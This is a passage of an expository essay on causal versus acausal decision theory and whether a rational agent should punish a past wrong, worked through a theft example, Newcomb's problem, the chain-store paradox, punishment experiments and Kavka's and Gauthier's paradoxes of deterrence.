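# Acausal and causal decision theory on punishing past actions

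## The problem of punishing what is already done

Causal decision theory and acausal decision theory are rival accounts of how a rational agent should choose. They lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but differ when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction. This happens often with punishment, because people who hold back from a wrong for fear of a penalty are predicting what the punisher will do. If someone commits the wrong anyway, the punisher has to decide whether to spend resources on a penalty that can no longer prevent it. Under causal decision theory, the punisher should do so only if punishing brings some future benefit, while under some acausal theories the punisher should do so provided the offender's choice depended on a good enough prediction of the punisher's response. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that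 punishes people who did not help to create it, takes this acausal reasoning much further.

A thief is thinking of robbing a house. He predicts from the owner's character what she would do on finding the theft, and he steals only if he predicts that she would let it go. A theft costs her 1,000, and punishing him costs her another 100 in lawyers' fees or lost days. So she ends up at 0 if he leaves the house alone, −1,000 if he steals and she does nothing, and −1,100 if he steals and she punishes him. She is about to move away, she gets no satisfaction from punishing, and nobody else will ever learn what she did. These assumptions remove the usual reasons for punishing, nearly all of which concern the future, such as keeping up a reputation or frightening other thieves. In this example, the one-off theft case, the owner is the punisher, whether or not she punishes anybody, and the thief is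 the offender. He is also a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

The outcome depends heavily on how well the thief predicts the owner's response. Let r be the probability that his prediction matches what she would in fact do if she came home to a theft. At r = 0.5 his prediction is no better than a coin toss. At r = 0.9 he robs nine in ten of the owners who would let the matter drop, and one in ten of those who would punish. At r = 1 he never robs an owner who would punish, so no punishment is ever carried out.

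Being disposed to punish therefore protects the owner, but the act of punishing costs her 100 and protects nothing. The economist Robert Frank based a theory of the emotions on this difference. Collins (2012) summarises the theory in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Anger works as a commitment device because it drives people to punish a cheat even when they calculate that they shouldn't, and cheats who know this about someone are less likely to try. Collins doubts part of this theory, since emotions look easy to fake and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Anyone who shares the doubt should put r some way below 1. But anger explains only why an owner might punish without deliberating, and the puzzle concerns an owner who calmly does the sums.

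Legal philosophers have discussed the same structure. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) describes practices in which prevention alone would not justify inflicting a harm, but the wrong justifies threatening it, and inflicting it may in some cases become permissible once the threat has failed. Finkelstein asks what the punisher may do to the offender, whereas decision theorists ask the narrower question of whether punishing is the better choice for the owner, given what she herself cares about.

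### Expected utility and the word "if"

Decision theorists usually score an act by its expected utility. They list the states the world might be in, ask how good the act would be in each, and average those values, weighting each by its probability:

EU(act) = the sum, over all states, of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

Suppose the owner can buy a lock for 50 that cuts the chance of a theft from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Without it she expects to lose 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. With it she expects to lose 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150, so she buys the lock. (Money stands in for utility here, which means that losing 1,000 is exactly ten times as bad as losing 100.)

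The probabilities of the outcomes have to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying makes him more likely to pass.

Everyone in the debate accepts this. They disagree about how to read the "if" when an act is correlated with a state but doesn't cause it. In an example from the philosopher Fusco, learning that one has a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that one is rich, but buying a Rolex doesn't make anyone rich.

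In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, so an act can be better merely because it is a sign of a good outcome. An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she already knows. In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" is causal, so what an act is a sign of doesn't matter in itself. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The two theories agree about the lock because it causally lowers the chance of a theft.

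### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case for distinguishing the two theories. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The contents will not change, and the player may now take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

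| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent compares the entries within each column. Let p be her probability that the million is there. Her choice cannot affect the contents, so p is the same whichever act she considers. Taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever p is. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one option is better than the other in every state. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates it with an opaque box that has no back and a friend of the player who stands behind it and can see inside. Whether the friend sees a million or an empty box, the player would be $1,000 better off taking both.

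An EDT agent lets p depend on her choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99 per cent, though *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) notes that Nozick's original gives no such figure. At that accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. The predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss for one box to have the higher expected value, since the two values are equal at an accuracy of 0.5005.

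Many readers of *Scientific American* found that threshold themselves and saw no further problem. Nozick reviewed their letters in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 wanted one box, 37 wanted both, and the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent favoured both and 31 per cent favoured one.

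Several letter writers thought people who take both boxes are trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes himself, replied that this was too simple. Someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to get $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right.

Nozick sided with those who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because of a different case. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom carried a gene for a painful disease that strikes in the middle thirties. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, though not enormously so. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball because doing so would be a good sign about who his father was. Nozick argued that who the father was "is fixed and determined", and that the contents of the box are too.

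Some evidential theorists deny that their theory leads the man to choose baseball. They argue that he can notice his own inclination before he chooses, and that his choice then gives him no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out the drawback that an EDT agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

One-boxers argue that they end up with more money. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's predictor has decided to reward irrationality, and Yudkowsky compares this to being offered a fortune for believing that the sky is green. The comparison is poor because a prize for that belief goes to people with a particular defect in their thinking, while the predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares reply, responds only to what the player will do, however she arrives at it. Their reply answers the charge that the game is rigged against one style of reasoning, but it doesn't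 answer the dominance argument, which doesn't depend on whether the game is fair.

In the one-off theft case, the thief plays the role of Newcomb's predictor. An untouched house corresponds to the million, and the 100 that the owner saves by leaving a theft unpunished corresponds to the extra thousand. The match is imperfect because the owner decides only after discovering the theft, while Newcomb's player must choose without seeing into the opaque box.

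### What "acausal" means

No acausal decision theory involves a choice that changes the past, although the word "acausal" suggests one. No signal travels from the owner's decision to the thief's earlier deliberation, and punishing him does not undo the theft.

In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), the AI researcher Gary Drescher gave the clearest illustration of what the theories do involve. He assumes a deterministic universe and defines a property that its total state at a moment has if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had the property a billion years ago, and otherwise it lacked it. His choice doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. But if he wanted the universe to have had the property, he would be foolish to keep his hand down on the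 grounds that the past is beyond his control.

The property matters when there is a predictor, which examines the state of the world, works out what the player will do, and makes a million dollars depend on the answer. In the thief's case, a burglary depends on it. Without a predictor, it is fair to object that the property is trivial, little more than the hand-raising under another description, and that nobody has ever cared about it. Drescher admitted that he was offering intuitions and had no worked-out theory of the relation he relied on, the "would be" in "what would be the case if I did this".

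The theories disagree about which facts the owner should hold fixed when she compares punishing the thief with letting the theft go. If she follows CDT, she varies only her act and whatever it would cause, so she holds the thief's earlier prediction fixed. If she follows EDT, she holds fixed what she already knows and updates her estimate of everything else as if she had learned of her own act. Acausal decision theory is the umbrella term for theories that, like EDT, evaluate a choice partly by things it does not cause, such as an earlier prediction of that choice.

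### A family of theories

Nozick's 1969 paper set the dominance argument against the expected-utility rule of the time, which used conditional probabilities. Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to resolve the conflict in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They started from the idea that a rational person asks what would happen if he performed each act. They then distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in bringing about the agent's goals, which earlier theorists had conflated, and argued that the agent should maximise efficacy. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) have been distinct camps ever since.

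Nozick also challenged one-boxers to explain the difference if they ignore dominance when facing a predictor but respect it when the fixed fact is a man's parentage. Much of the later acausal work is in effect an attempt to do so. Leslie (1991) used "quasi-causing" for dependence that falls short of true causation. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher defended taking one box with a theory he later described as a modified form of evidentialism.

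The next steps came from the online forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), remarking that Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Dai pictured the agent as a program choosing its own output. Any logically equivalent program, wherever it runs, must give the same output on the same input, so the choice has logical as well as physical consequences. The agent also does not explicitly update its probabilities on what it observes. The proposal came to be called updateless decision theory. In such a theory, before observing anything, an agent picks the rule for responding that looks best, and then follows it whatever she sees.

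Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010. It adds the agent's computation to an ordinary cause-and-effect diagram, so the same computation can appear in both the agent and the predictor's model of her. In 2017, he and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT), which puts the idea into a single rule: an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs that procedure or accurately predicts it.

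FDT answers Nozick's challenge. A predictor models the player's reasoning, so its prediction depends on the outcome of that reasoning, whereas a gene contains no such model. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and, in the case of the uncertain father, goes to graduate school.

EDT and FDT agree on the standard Newcomb's problem but can disagree about punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version in which both boxes are transparent and the player can see the million. An FDT agent still leaves the thousand behind. An EDT agent takes it, because she already knows what the predictor did and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The robbed owner likewise already knows that the thief came. If she reasons by FDT or an updateless theory, the thief's earlier prediction can still count in favour of punishing him, provided r is high enough. If she reasons by EDT, the only thing she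 learns by punishing him is that she loses another 100, so she lets him go, as a CDT agent would.

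## Why causal decision theory does not punish

The owner comes home to a theft and has to decide what to do about it. If she follows CDT, she compares what each response would bring about from now on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a formal tool for such comparisons, the do-operator, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to write the CDT rule:

choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

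Here V is the value of the outcome to the agent, E(V) is its expected value, and OBS = x is whatever she has observed. Without the "do", this would be the rule for EDT.

Using the operator requires a diagram of what causes what, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To evaluate an act, the agent fixes the act, follows the arrows leading out of it, and recalculates everything they reach, leaving everything else unchanged. She never reasons backwards from the act to its causes, as someone would who bought a Rolex and concluded that he must be rich.

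In the one-off theft case, the owner's character has an arrow to the thief's prediction and another to her response. The prediction leads to the theft, and the theft and the response together determine her losses. Her response and his prediction are therefore correlated through her character, but no arrow runs from the response to the prediction. When she evaluates do(punish), she changes only her losses:

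- punish: −1,000 − 100 = −1,100
- let it go: −1,000

She lets it go. The thief's accuracy, r, appears nowhere in the calculation.

The causal operator makes little difference here, because the victim has seen the theft and both theories treat it as certain. It matters more if she has to send her lawyer instructions from abroad, after the thief has decided but before she knows whether he came. Let q be her probability that he did. An instruction to punish any theft is worth −1,100q, and an instruction to let it go is worth −1,000q. Because the operator keeps q the same for both instructions, leniency is better by 100q, however good a predictor the thief is.

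Other versions of CDT don't use diagrams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by David Lewis, in which the agent lists hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. She works out how good the act would be under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by her present probabilities for the hypotheses. Every hypothesis the robbed owner still believes includes the theft, and under every one of them punishing leaves her another 100 worse off. The versions of CDT can give different answers in unusual cases, but they agree in this one.

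A thief who predicts that the owner will not punish him will steal. A CDT owner therefore loses 900 on average at r = 0.9, and 1,000 at r = 1. She would gladly have committed to punishing before he made his prediction, but it is now too late. Causal theorists say that she is unfortunate but has not reasoned badly.

### Threats that nobody believes

Game theorists reached the same conclusion while studying threats. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to make an opponent worse off if they act against one's wishes. The threatener has to carry out the threat only if it fails, and by then doing so is burdensome and the threatener may have no reason to do it. An opponent who can see that the threatener would have no reason to follow through will ignore the threat, which game theorists call not credible.

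To treat the theft as a game, we need payoffs for the thief too. Suppose he gains the 1,000 he takes, and punishment would cost him 3,000. He moves first, and the owner responds only if he steals.

| | Owner would let it go | Owner would punish |
|---|---|---|
| Thief steals | owner −1,000, thief +1,000 | owner −1,100, thief −2,000 |
| Thief stays away | both 0 | both 0 |

Backward induction solves such a game from its last move. The owner moves last, and after a theft she does better by not punishing the thief. He can work that out, so he compares +1,000 with 0 and steals. He needs to know only her payoffs and that she acts on them, whereas in the earlier version he predicted her response from her character.

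The older test for a solution, Nash equilibrium, gives a less definite answer. A pair of plans passes if neither player could do better by changing plan while the other's plan stays the same. If nobody randomises, two pairs pass. In one, the thief steals and the owner lets it go. In the other, she plans to punish theft and he stays away. He can't gain by stealing, since she would punish him, and she can't gain by changing her plan, since she never has to carry it out while he stays away. This second equilibrium therefore depends on a plan that she would abandon if he did steal.

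The economist Thomas Schelling called this an incredible threat. The idea was intuitive but hard to formalise (Kamiński 2017). Reinhard Selten formalised it in 1965 with subgame perfection. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from a point at which the player to move knows everything that has happened. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The owner's plan to punish fails this test in the subgame that follows a theft, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the theft occurs.

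Some threats pass the test. In Slantchev's simplified account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States would lose more by doing nothing than by fighting, so the Soviets can expect a fight and they hold back. The owner's threat would also be credible if she lost more than 100 by letting a theft go.

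Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should treat finite games of this kind as ordinary one-person decision problems. At each move, the player assigns probabilities to every later choice and works backwards. The owner moves last, so she faces the CDT calculation again. The approach matters more for a player who moves early and isn't sure how the others will respond.

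### The chain-store paradox

Selten's chain-store game, published in 1978, tests whether the owner's trouble comes from having only one thief to deal with, and whether a punisher who faces many future offenders would have good reason to make an example of the first. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter their local market, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market peacefully or start a price war.

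| | Chain's profit | Competitor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

A price war is a costly punishment. If the threat of a price war kept every competitor out, the chain would make 20 × 5 = 100.

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter. It gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it shares, and the competitor, foreseeing this, enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war could benefit the chain only by keeping the twentieth competitor out. But that competitor will enter whatever happens, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it makes 20 × 2 = 40.

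Selten found the argument valid but its conclusion hard to act on. He thought deterrence was the sensible way to play and admitted that he would try it himself. Trockel shows why with an example in which the first seven competitors enter and the chain fights all of them, earning nothing. The eighth then has to decide whether to believe an abstract proof that the chain will share or the evidence of seven price wars. If the eighth and the next eight competitors stay out, the chain makes 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns, which is more than the 40 it would make by sharing everywhere, whatever happens in the last four towns.

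The induction depends on the competitors being certain about the chain's payoffs and reasoning. In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, modeled competitors who slightly suspect that the chain is of an unusual kind, one that profits from price wars or can't respond in any other way. Each price war makes the remaining competitors think this is more likely. With the payoffs above, a competitor should stay out once the probability of a fight exceeds one half. An ordinary chain therefore has a reason to fight early on, so that competitors mistake it for the unusual kind. A fight lowers its payoff by 2, and each competitor it scares away raises its payoff by 3. In these models nearly all the competitors stay out, and the threat stops deterring them only near the end.

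A CDT agent can approve of those early price wars because they cause later competitors to stay away. But the doubt gives her no reason to fight in the twentieth town.

Trockel wanted a solution that kept the competitors fully informed about the game. He observed that the chain might as well choose its response before the competitor moves, since the response matters only if the competitor enters. If the game is drawn in that order, a pair of strategies in which the competitor stays out and the chain would answer entry with a price war satisfies a test closely related to subgame perfection. Redrawing the game seems to hide the difficulty more than remove it. The chain's plan passes because the competitor stays out and the chain never has to carry it out. Once a competitor has entered, a price war still costs the chain 2. Trockel accepts that the change makes the threat no more plausible in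 a single town, and he relies on repetition to make it believable. The owner in the one-off theft case is in the same position as the chain in its last town.

### When a causal reasoner does punish

CDT often recommends punishment when the punisher may face later offences, as most punishers do. If the owner were staying in the house, punishing would cost her 100, and each theft it prevented would save her 1,000. Punishing would be worthwhile if it cut the expected number of later thefts by more than one tenth. For example, if it lowered the chance of one further burglary from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, she would save an expected 200 by spending 100.

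She could get that reduction in several ways. The same thief might come back, and having been punished for the first theft, he might expect to be punished for another. The chain-store argument starts from the last visit, so it applies if both of them know which visit that will be, but not if neither does. Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish* that, for this reason, experimenters who study cooperation often don't tell their subjects which round is the last.

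Other thieves might hear what she did and leave her alone. This is the chain store's reputational motive, and it requires onlookers or gossip. Prison would also keep this thief away from her house, even if nobody learned anything from his sentence. If she cares about her neighbours, preventing him from stealing from them is another reason to imprison him.

A preference for retribution, by contrast, can lead a CDT owner to punish even if there will be no later thefts. Suppose she would enjoy seeing the thief suffer and would pay up to 150 for it. Punishing him is then worth −1,100 + 150 = −950 to her, which is better than the −1,000 from not punishing, so she punishes. Her taste for revenge changes the value of the outcome but not her decision rule. It also makes her threat credible, so a thief who knows about her preference stays away and she never has to punish him. Anger protects people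 in this way in Robert Frank's theory of the emotions, and nothing acausal is involved.

### Punishment among strangers

People do punish strangers at their own expense, even when they have nothing obvious to gain. The best-known evidence is an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Players in groups could put money into a common pool that benefited everyone, but each player did best by contributing nothing while the others paid. The groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice. Sigmund reports that contributions began slightly above half of what players had and fell over six rounds without punishment. When players could pay to fine one another, contributions began close to 60 per cent and rose over six rounds.

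The fines could not benefit the player who paid for them, but as Elster (2005) points out, a player who has been fined may cooperate more in later games, which would benefit third parties. A CDT agent who cared about those third parties might therefore pay for the fine.

Fudenberg and Pathak (2008), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, removed most of this benefit by hiding the punishment. They recruited 132 subjects from universities around Boston and placed them in anonymous groups of four that were reshuffled every round. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could punish them, giving up 1 unit for every 3 they took away. In two of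 the six sessions, players learned after each round how much they had been punished. In the other four, they found out only after ten rounds, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

Players punished more often when punishment was hidden. Hiding it should have had the opposite effect if people punished to reform others. In the first round, about 35 per cent of the players punished somebody when punishment was hidden, compared with 20 per cent when it was visible. Over all the rounds, the gap was about 12 percentage points in the same direction, and players also spent slightly more on punishment when it was hidden. They contributed between 60 and 65 per cent of their tokens when punishment was hidden and between 35 and 45 per cent when it was visible.

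Players still punished when punishment was hidden and had therefore lost its most obvious purpose. That finding is safer than the conclusion that hiding punishment makes people more generous. There were only six sessions, and two held on the same day, one of each type, had similarly low contributions, so some of the difference may come from who turned up. Players may also have contributed because they correctly expected others to punish free riders, in which case the fear of a penalty influenced them even though they never saw one.

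The players eventually learned of their punishment, and might have behaved better outside the laboratory as a result. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) ruled out this possibility in some of its games. In the study, 111 men played 54 one-off games each, always with different partners. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could entrust money to a third player, the trustee, who might return half of what he received, a quarter or nothing. The punisher could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs to reduce the trustee's payoff by twice that amount. In half the games, the trustee would never find out that he had been punished, because the experimenters had arranged the payments so that he couldn't infer it from what he earned.

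Punishers still spent more to punish trustees who returned nothing than to punish those who returned a fair share. They also punished less when a computer had decided the return, so dislike of unequal payoffs can't be the whole explanation. They punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they cared about teaching a lesson as well.

The hidden games closely resemble the one-off theft case, but they can't show that people reject CDT, because they record only choices. A choice depends on both what a person wants and the rule he uses to pursue it. A CDT agent who enjoys retribution would pay for hidden punishment. An agent with no such taste might also pay, because he follows an acausal theory and thinks the trustee predicted his response. Someone else might pay without calculating, out of a habit formed among people he meets every day.

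Punishers' sensitivity to cost doesn't settle the matter either. *The Demand for Punishment* reports that people who pay to punish free riders respond to changes in the price of punishing and in their own income. This fits an ordinary economic agent with social preferences. But an acausal punisher would respond to price too, since a policy of punishing becomes less attractive as it gets more expensive. People's stated reasons also don't help much. Crockett and colleagues' punishers rated retribution as a motive at only 1.75 out of 5 on average, against 3.06 for deterrence, and those who rated retribution higher were no more inclined to punish in secret.

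The experiments are a poor setting for acausal reasoning because the trustee knew nothing about the particular stranger who might punish him. At best he could guess how people in general would respond, and his guess would have been the same whoever that stranger was. An acausal theorist with no taste for revenge would therefore have had little more reason to pay to punish him than a causal one. To separate the theories, an experimenter would have to measure how much each subject enjoys punishing, then vary how well the offender could predict that subject's response while keeping everything else the same.

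Under CDT, the owner should punish if everything that punishing would cause, including any satisfaction, is worth more than 100 to her. Functional decision theory gives her no reason to hold back in that case, so the two theories can disagree only when these benefits are worth less than 100. The one-off theft case sets them all to zero to make the disagreement as clear as possible. Even a small chance of preventing later thefts can justify punishing. If there were a 6 per cent chance that word of the punishment would get out and prevent two later thefts, that chance would be worth 120 to her, and she should punish the thief on causal grounds alone.

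## How a causal reasoner can still make threats that hold

A CDT owner lets the thief go once he has robbed her, but before he predicts her response, she has a good causal reason to make sure she would punish him. Suppose she can sign a contract that she can't cancel and that obliges her lawyer to pursue any thief at her expense. Signing it is a precommitment, a step that makes a later action certain or much more likely. At r = 0.9, her expected loss is 0.1 × 1,100 = 110 if she signs and 900 if she doesn't, so she should be willing to pay up to 790 for the contract.

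This calculation is entirely causal, because her signature comes before the thief's prediction and helps to cause it. If she signs after he has decided, the contract comes too late to help her.

Kavka (1978) reports in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that Schelling and other theorists of conflict noticed that someone trying to deter an opponent can benefit from having fewer options, lacking information or being irrational. They also discussed handing the decision to somebody else. The defender might pass it to a person known to be keen on punishing or to a machine that retaliates automatically, just as the owner hands it to a lawyer.

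She could also still decide for herself whether to punish, but make it more expensive not to. Suppose she signs a bond that makes her forfeit 200 to a political party she detests if she ever lets a theft go unpunished. After a theft, punishing leaves her at −1,100 and letting it go leaves her at −1,200, so as an ordinary CDT agent she punishes.

Binding oneself has a drawback, though. Dworkin (1985) points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that a retaliation machine makes an attack less likely because the threat is more credible, but removes the chance to change one's mind if the attack comes anyway. Similarly, an owner whose lawyer must pursue every thief can't stop the lawyer when the thief turns out to be her nephew.

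Some early nuclear strategists seemed to want the benefits of a binding device without having one. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that for deterrence to work "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Zagare (2023), in *Double Deterrence*, objects that such a theory needs players who are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. The objection has little force against someone who has bound herself to punish, because binding herself can be rational. It is much stronger against an owner who has no contract to sign and hopes the thief will expect her to punish anyway.

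### Kavka's paradox

Kavka considered a threatener who can rely only on her own resolve. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies, so it has to intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

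A causal reasoner can still make threats that hold, because an intention can have effects that don't depend on carrying it out. Kavka called these autonomous effects. Someone who intends to buy bread normally gets nothing from the intention unless she goes to the shop. A deterrent intention works because the other side notices it, and when it works, nobody has to act on it. So there can be excellent reasons to have the intention even if there would be no good reason to carry it out.

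Kavka wrote mainly about morality. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) separated Kavka's paradox from a parallel one about rationality, in which forming an intention serves a person's ends but carrying it out would not. The owner faces this second paradox. If the thief can read her intentions, intending to punish him cuts her expected loss from 900 to 110, but she would lose 100 by punishing him and gain nothing.

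Lewis saw no paradox in cases where the defender can bluff successfully or make retaliation automatic, or where retaliating would do some good, for instance because the defender has staked a reputation on it. He thought that nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it was not paradoxical either, and that philosophers who treated it as a paradox were harming public debate.

A rational owner may be unable to form the intention to punish. Kavka argued that a rational person cannot intend to do something when she knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to do it. The owner can pledge to punish, but she knows that when the time comes she will see no point in it. A vengeful owner does not have this problem. In the moral version of the paradox, Kavka reached the uncomfortable conclusion that a good person might have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education,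 so that her future self would be willing to retaliate.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed that the difficulty can arise without threats. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight. If you have it, the money reaches your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

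You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Knowing this, you can't intend to drink, however much you would like to. Kavka compared intentions to beliefs, since reasons for acting limit what a person can intend much as evidence limits what she can believe.

The owner's position is slightly harder than the toxin drinker's. The billionaire pays the drinker for intending to drink the toxin, even if the drinker later decides not to. The thief in the one-off theft case predicts what the owner would do, so an owner who sincerely intended to punish but always relented would not deter a thief who predicts accurately.

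### Whether to carry out a threat that was worth making

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that rational people keep their agreements, proposed a way to remove the conflict between intention and act. As MacIntosh (2013) summarises it in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, an intention is rational if forming it maximises expected utility, and an act is rational if intending it maximised expected utility. On this view, the owner should form the intention to punish, because she expects to lose 110 if she does and 900 if she doesn't. If the thief comes anyway, she should punish him, even though doing so leaves her 100 worse off.

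This would also explain how she could form the intention. She can expect to have a reason to punish, namely that she was right to intend it. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if precommitments guaranteed that the threatener would carry out the threat. Without such a guarantee, she can still reconsider after a theft, and she needs a reason not to.

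Lewis admired most of Gauthier's paper but rejected its inference that an act is rational if the intention to do it was rational. He judged the two separately. Gauthier had called this inconsistent because nobody can accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong, even if the first causes the second.

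A CDT agent has to side with Lewis, because forming the intention to punish can influence the thief but punishing him afterwards can't. But Lewis's answer doesn't help an owner who hasn't yet formed the intention. If she agrees with Lewis, she knows that punishing would be a mistake, and Kavka's argument suggests that she then can't sincerely intend it without first becoming less rational.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacked Gauthier's step with an example. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats have become useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does him no good, since the robber already knows about the drug. On Gauthier's view, the burning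 is still rational because it results from the insanity, which the man was right to bring about.

Parfit found that hard to believe, and so would most people. The example shows that a useful disposition doesn't justify every act it leads to. But someone could still defend the owner with a narrower claim, that acting on a disposition is rational only when the disposition is useful because other people expect that act. The example is less damaging to this claim, because burning the manuscripts was a side effect of the drug and did nothing to discourage the robber, whereas the thief stays away from a punishing owner because he expects her to punish him.

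MacIntosh proposed changing the agent's preferences instead of her standard of rationality. Before the thief makes his prediction, the owner cares only about money. She expects that she would keep more of it if punishing a thief were worth more than 100 to her, so her current preferences favour acquiring this new one. Once she has it, she wants to punish a thief more than she wants to keep the money, so neither her intention nor her act goes against the preferences she has at the time. She is then much like the owner who would pay 150 to see a thief suffer, except that she acquired her preference for a reason.

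The new preference can be narrow. MacIntosh's agent wants to retaliate only against people her threat could have made less likely to offend. If the owner learns that the thief never considers how his victims will respond, she has no wish to punish him. After an ordinary theft, she has no reason to return to her old preferences, because doing so would leave her worse off by her new ones.

How she would acquire the preference is less clear. If she has to visit a hypnotist, the hypnotist is just another binding device. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational agent wouldn't need one, because her desires would change automatically when a change would serve them, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. This comparison seems doubtful. Evidence for a belief suggests that it is true, while the owner's calculation shows only that a desire would be useful to have, and the toxin drinker already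 knows that about his intention. Lewis had raised the related worry that a desire a person implants in herself to support a threat may not cohere with her other desires. Acting on it would then satisfy that desire without serving her desires as a whole.

### The harvest and the lane

Ten years after his original paper, Gauthier withdrew his defence of threats but kept most of what he had said about promises. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he explains the difference with two stories about neighbouring farmers.

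In the harvest story, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping his neighbour in return. The neighbour knows this and is a good judge of sincerity. He will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him of help in return.

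In the lane story, a lane runs from the public road past the first farm to the second. The two farmers have shared the upkeep of the stretch they both use. The farther farmer now proposes to stop contributing, because he expects the nearer one to maintain it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin, which would hurt them both, but he would rather do all the work himself than carry out the threat.

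Gauthier ranks the outcomes without giving them figures, so the figures here are invented to make comparison easier. Suppose the first farmer gains 10 from help with the harvest and loses 4 by returning it, while the nearer farmer loses 10 by maintaining the lane alone and 20 if the lane is ruined. The table shows each person's position after the neighbour has helped, the neighbour has stopped contributing or the thief has come.

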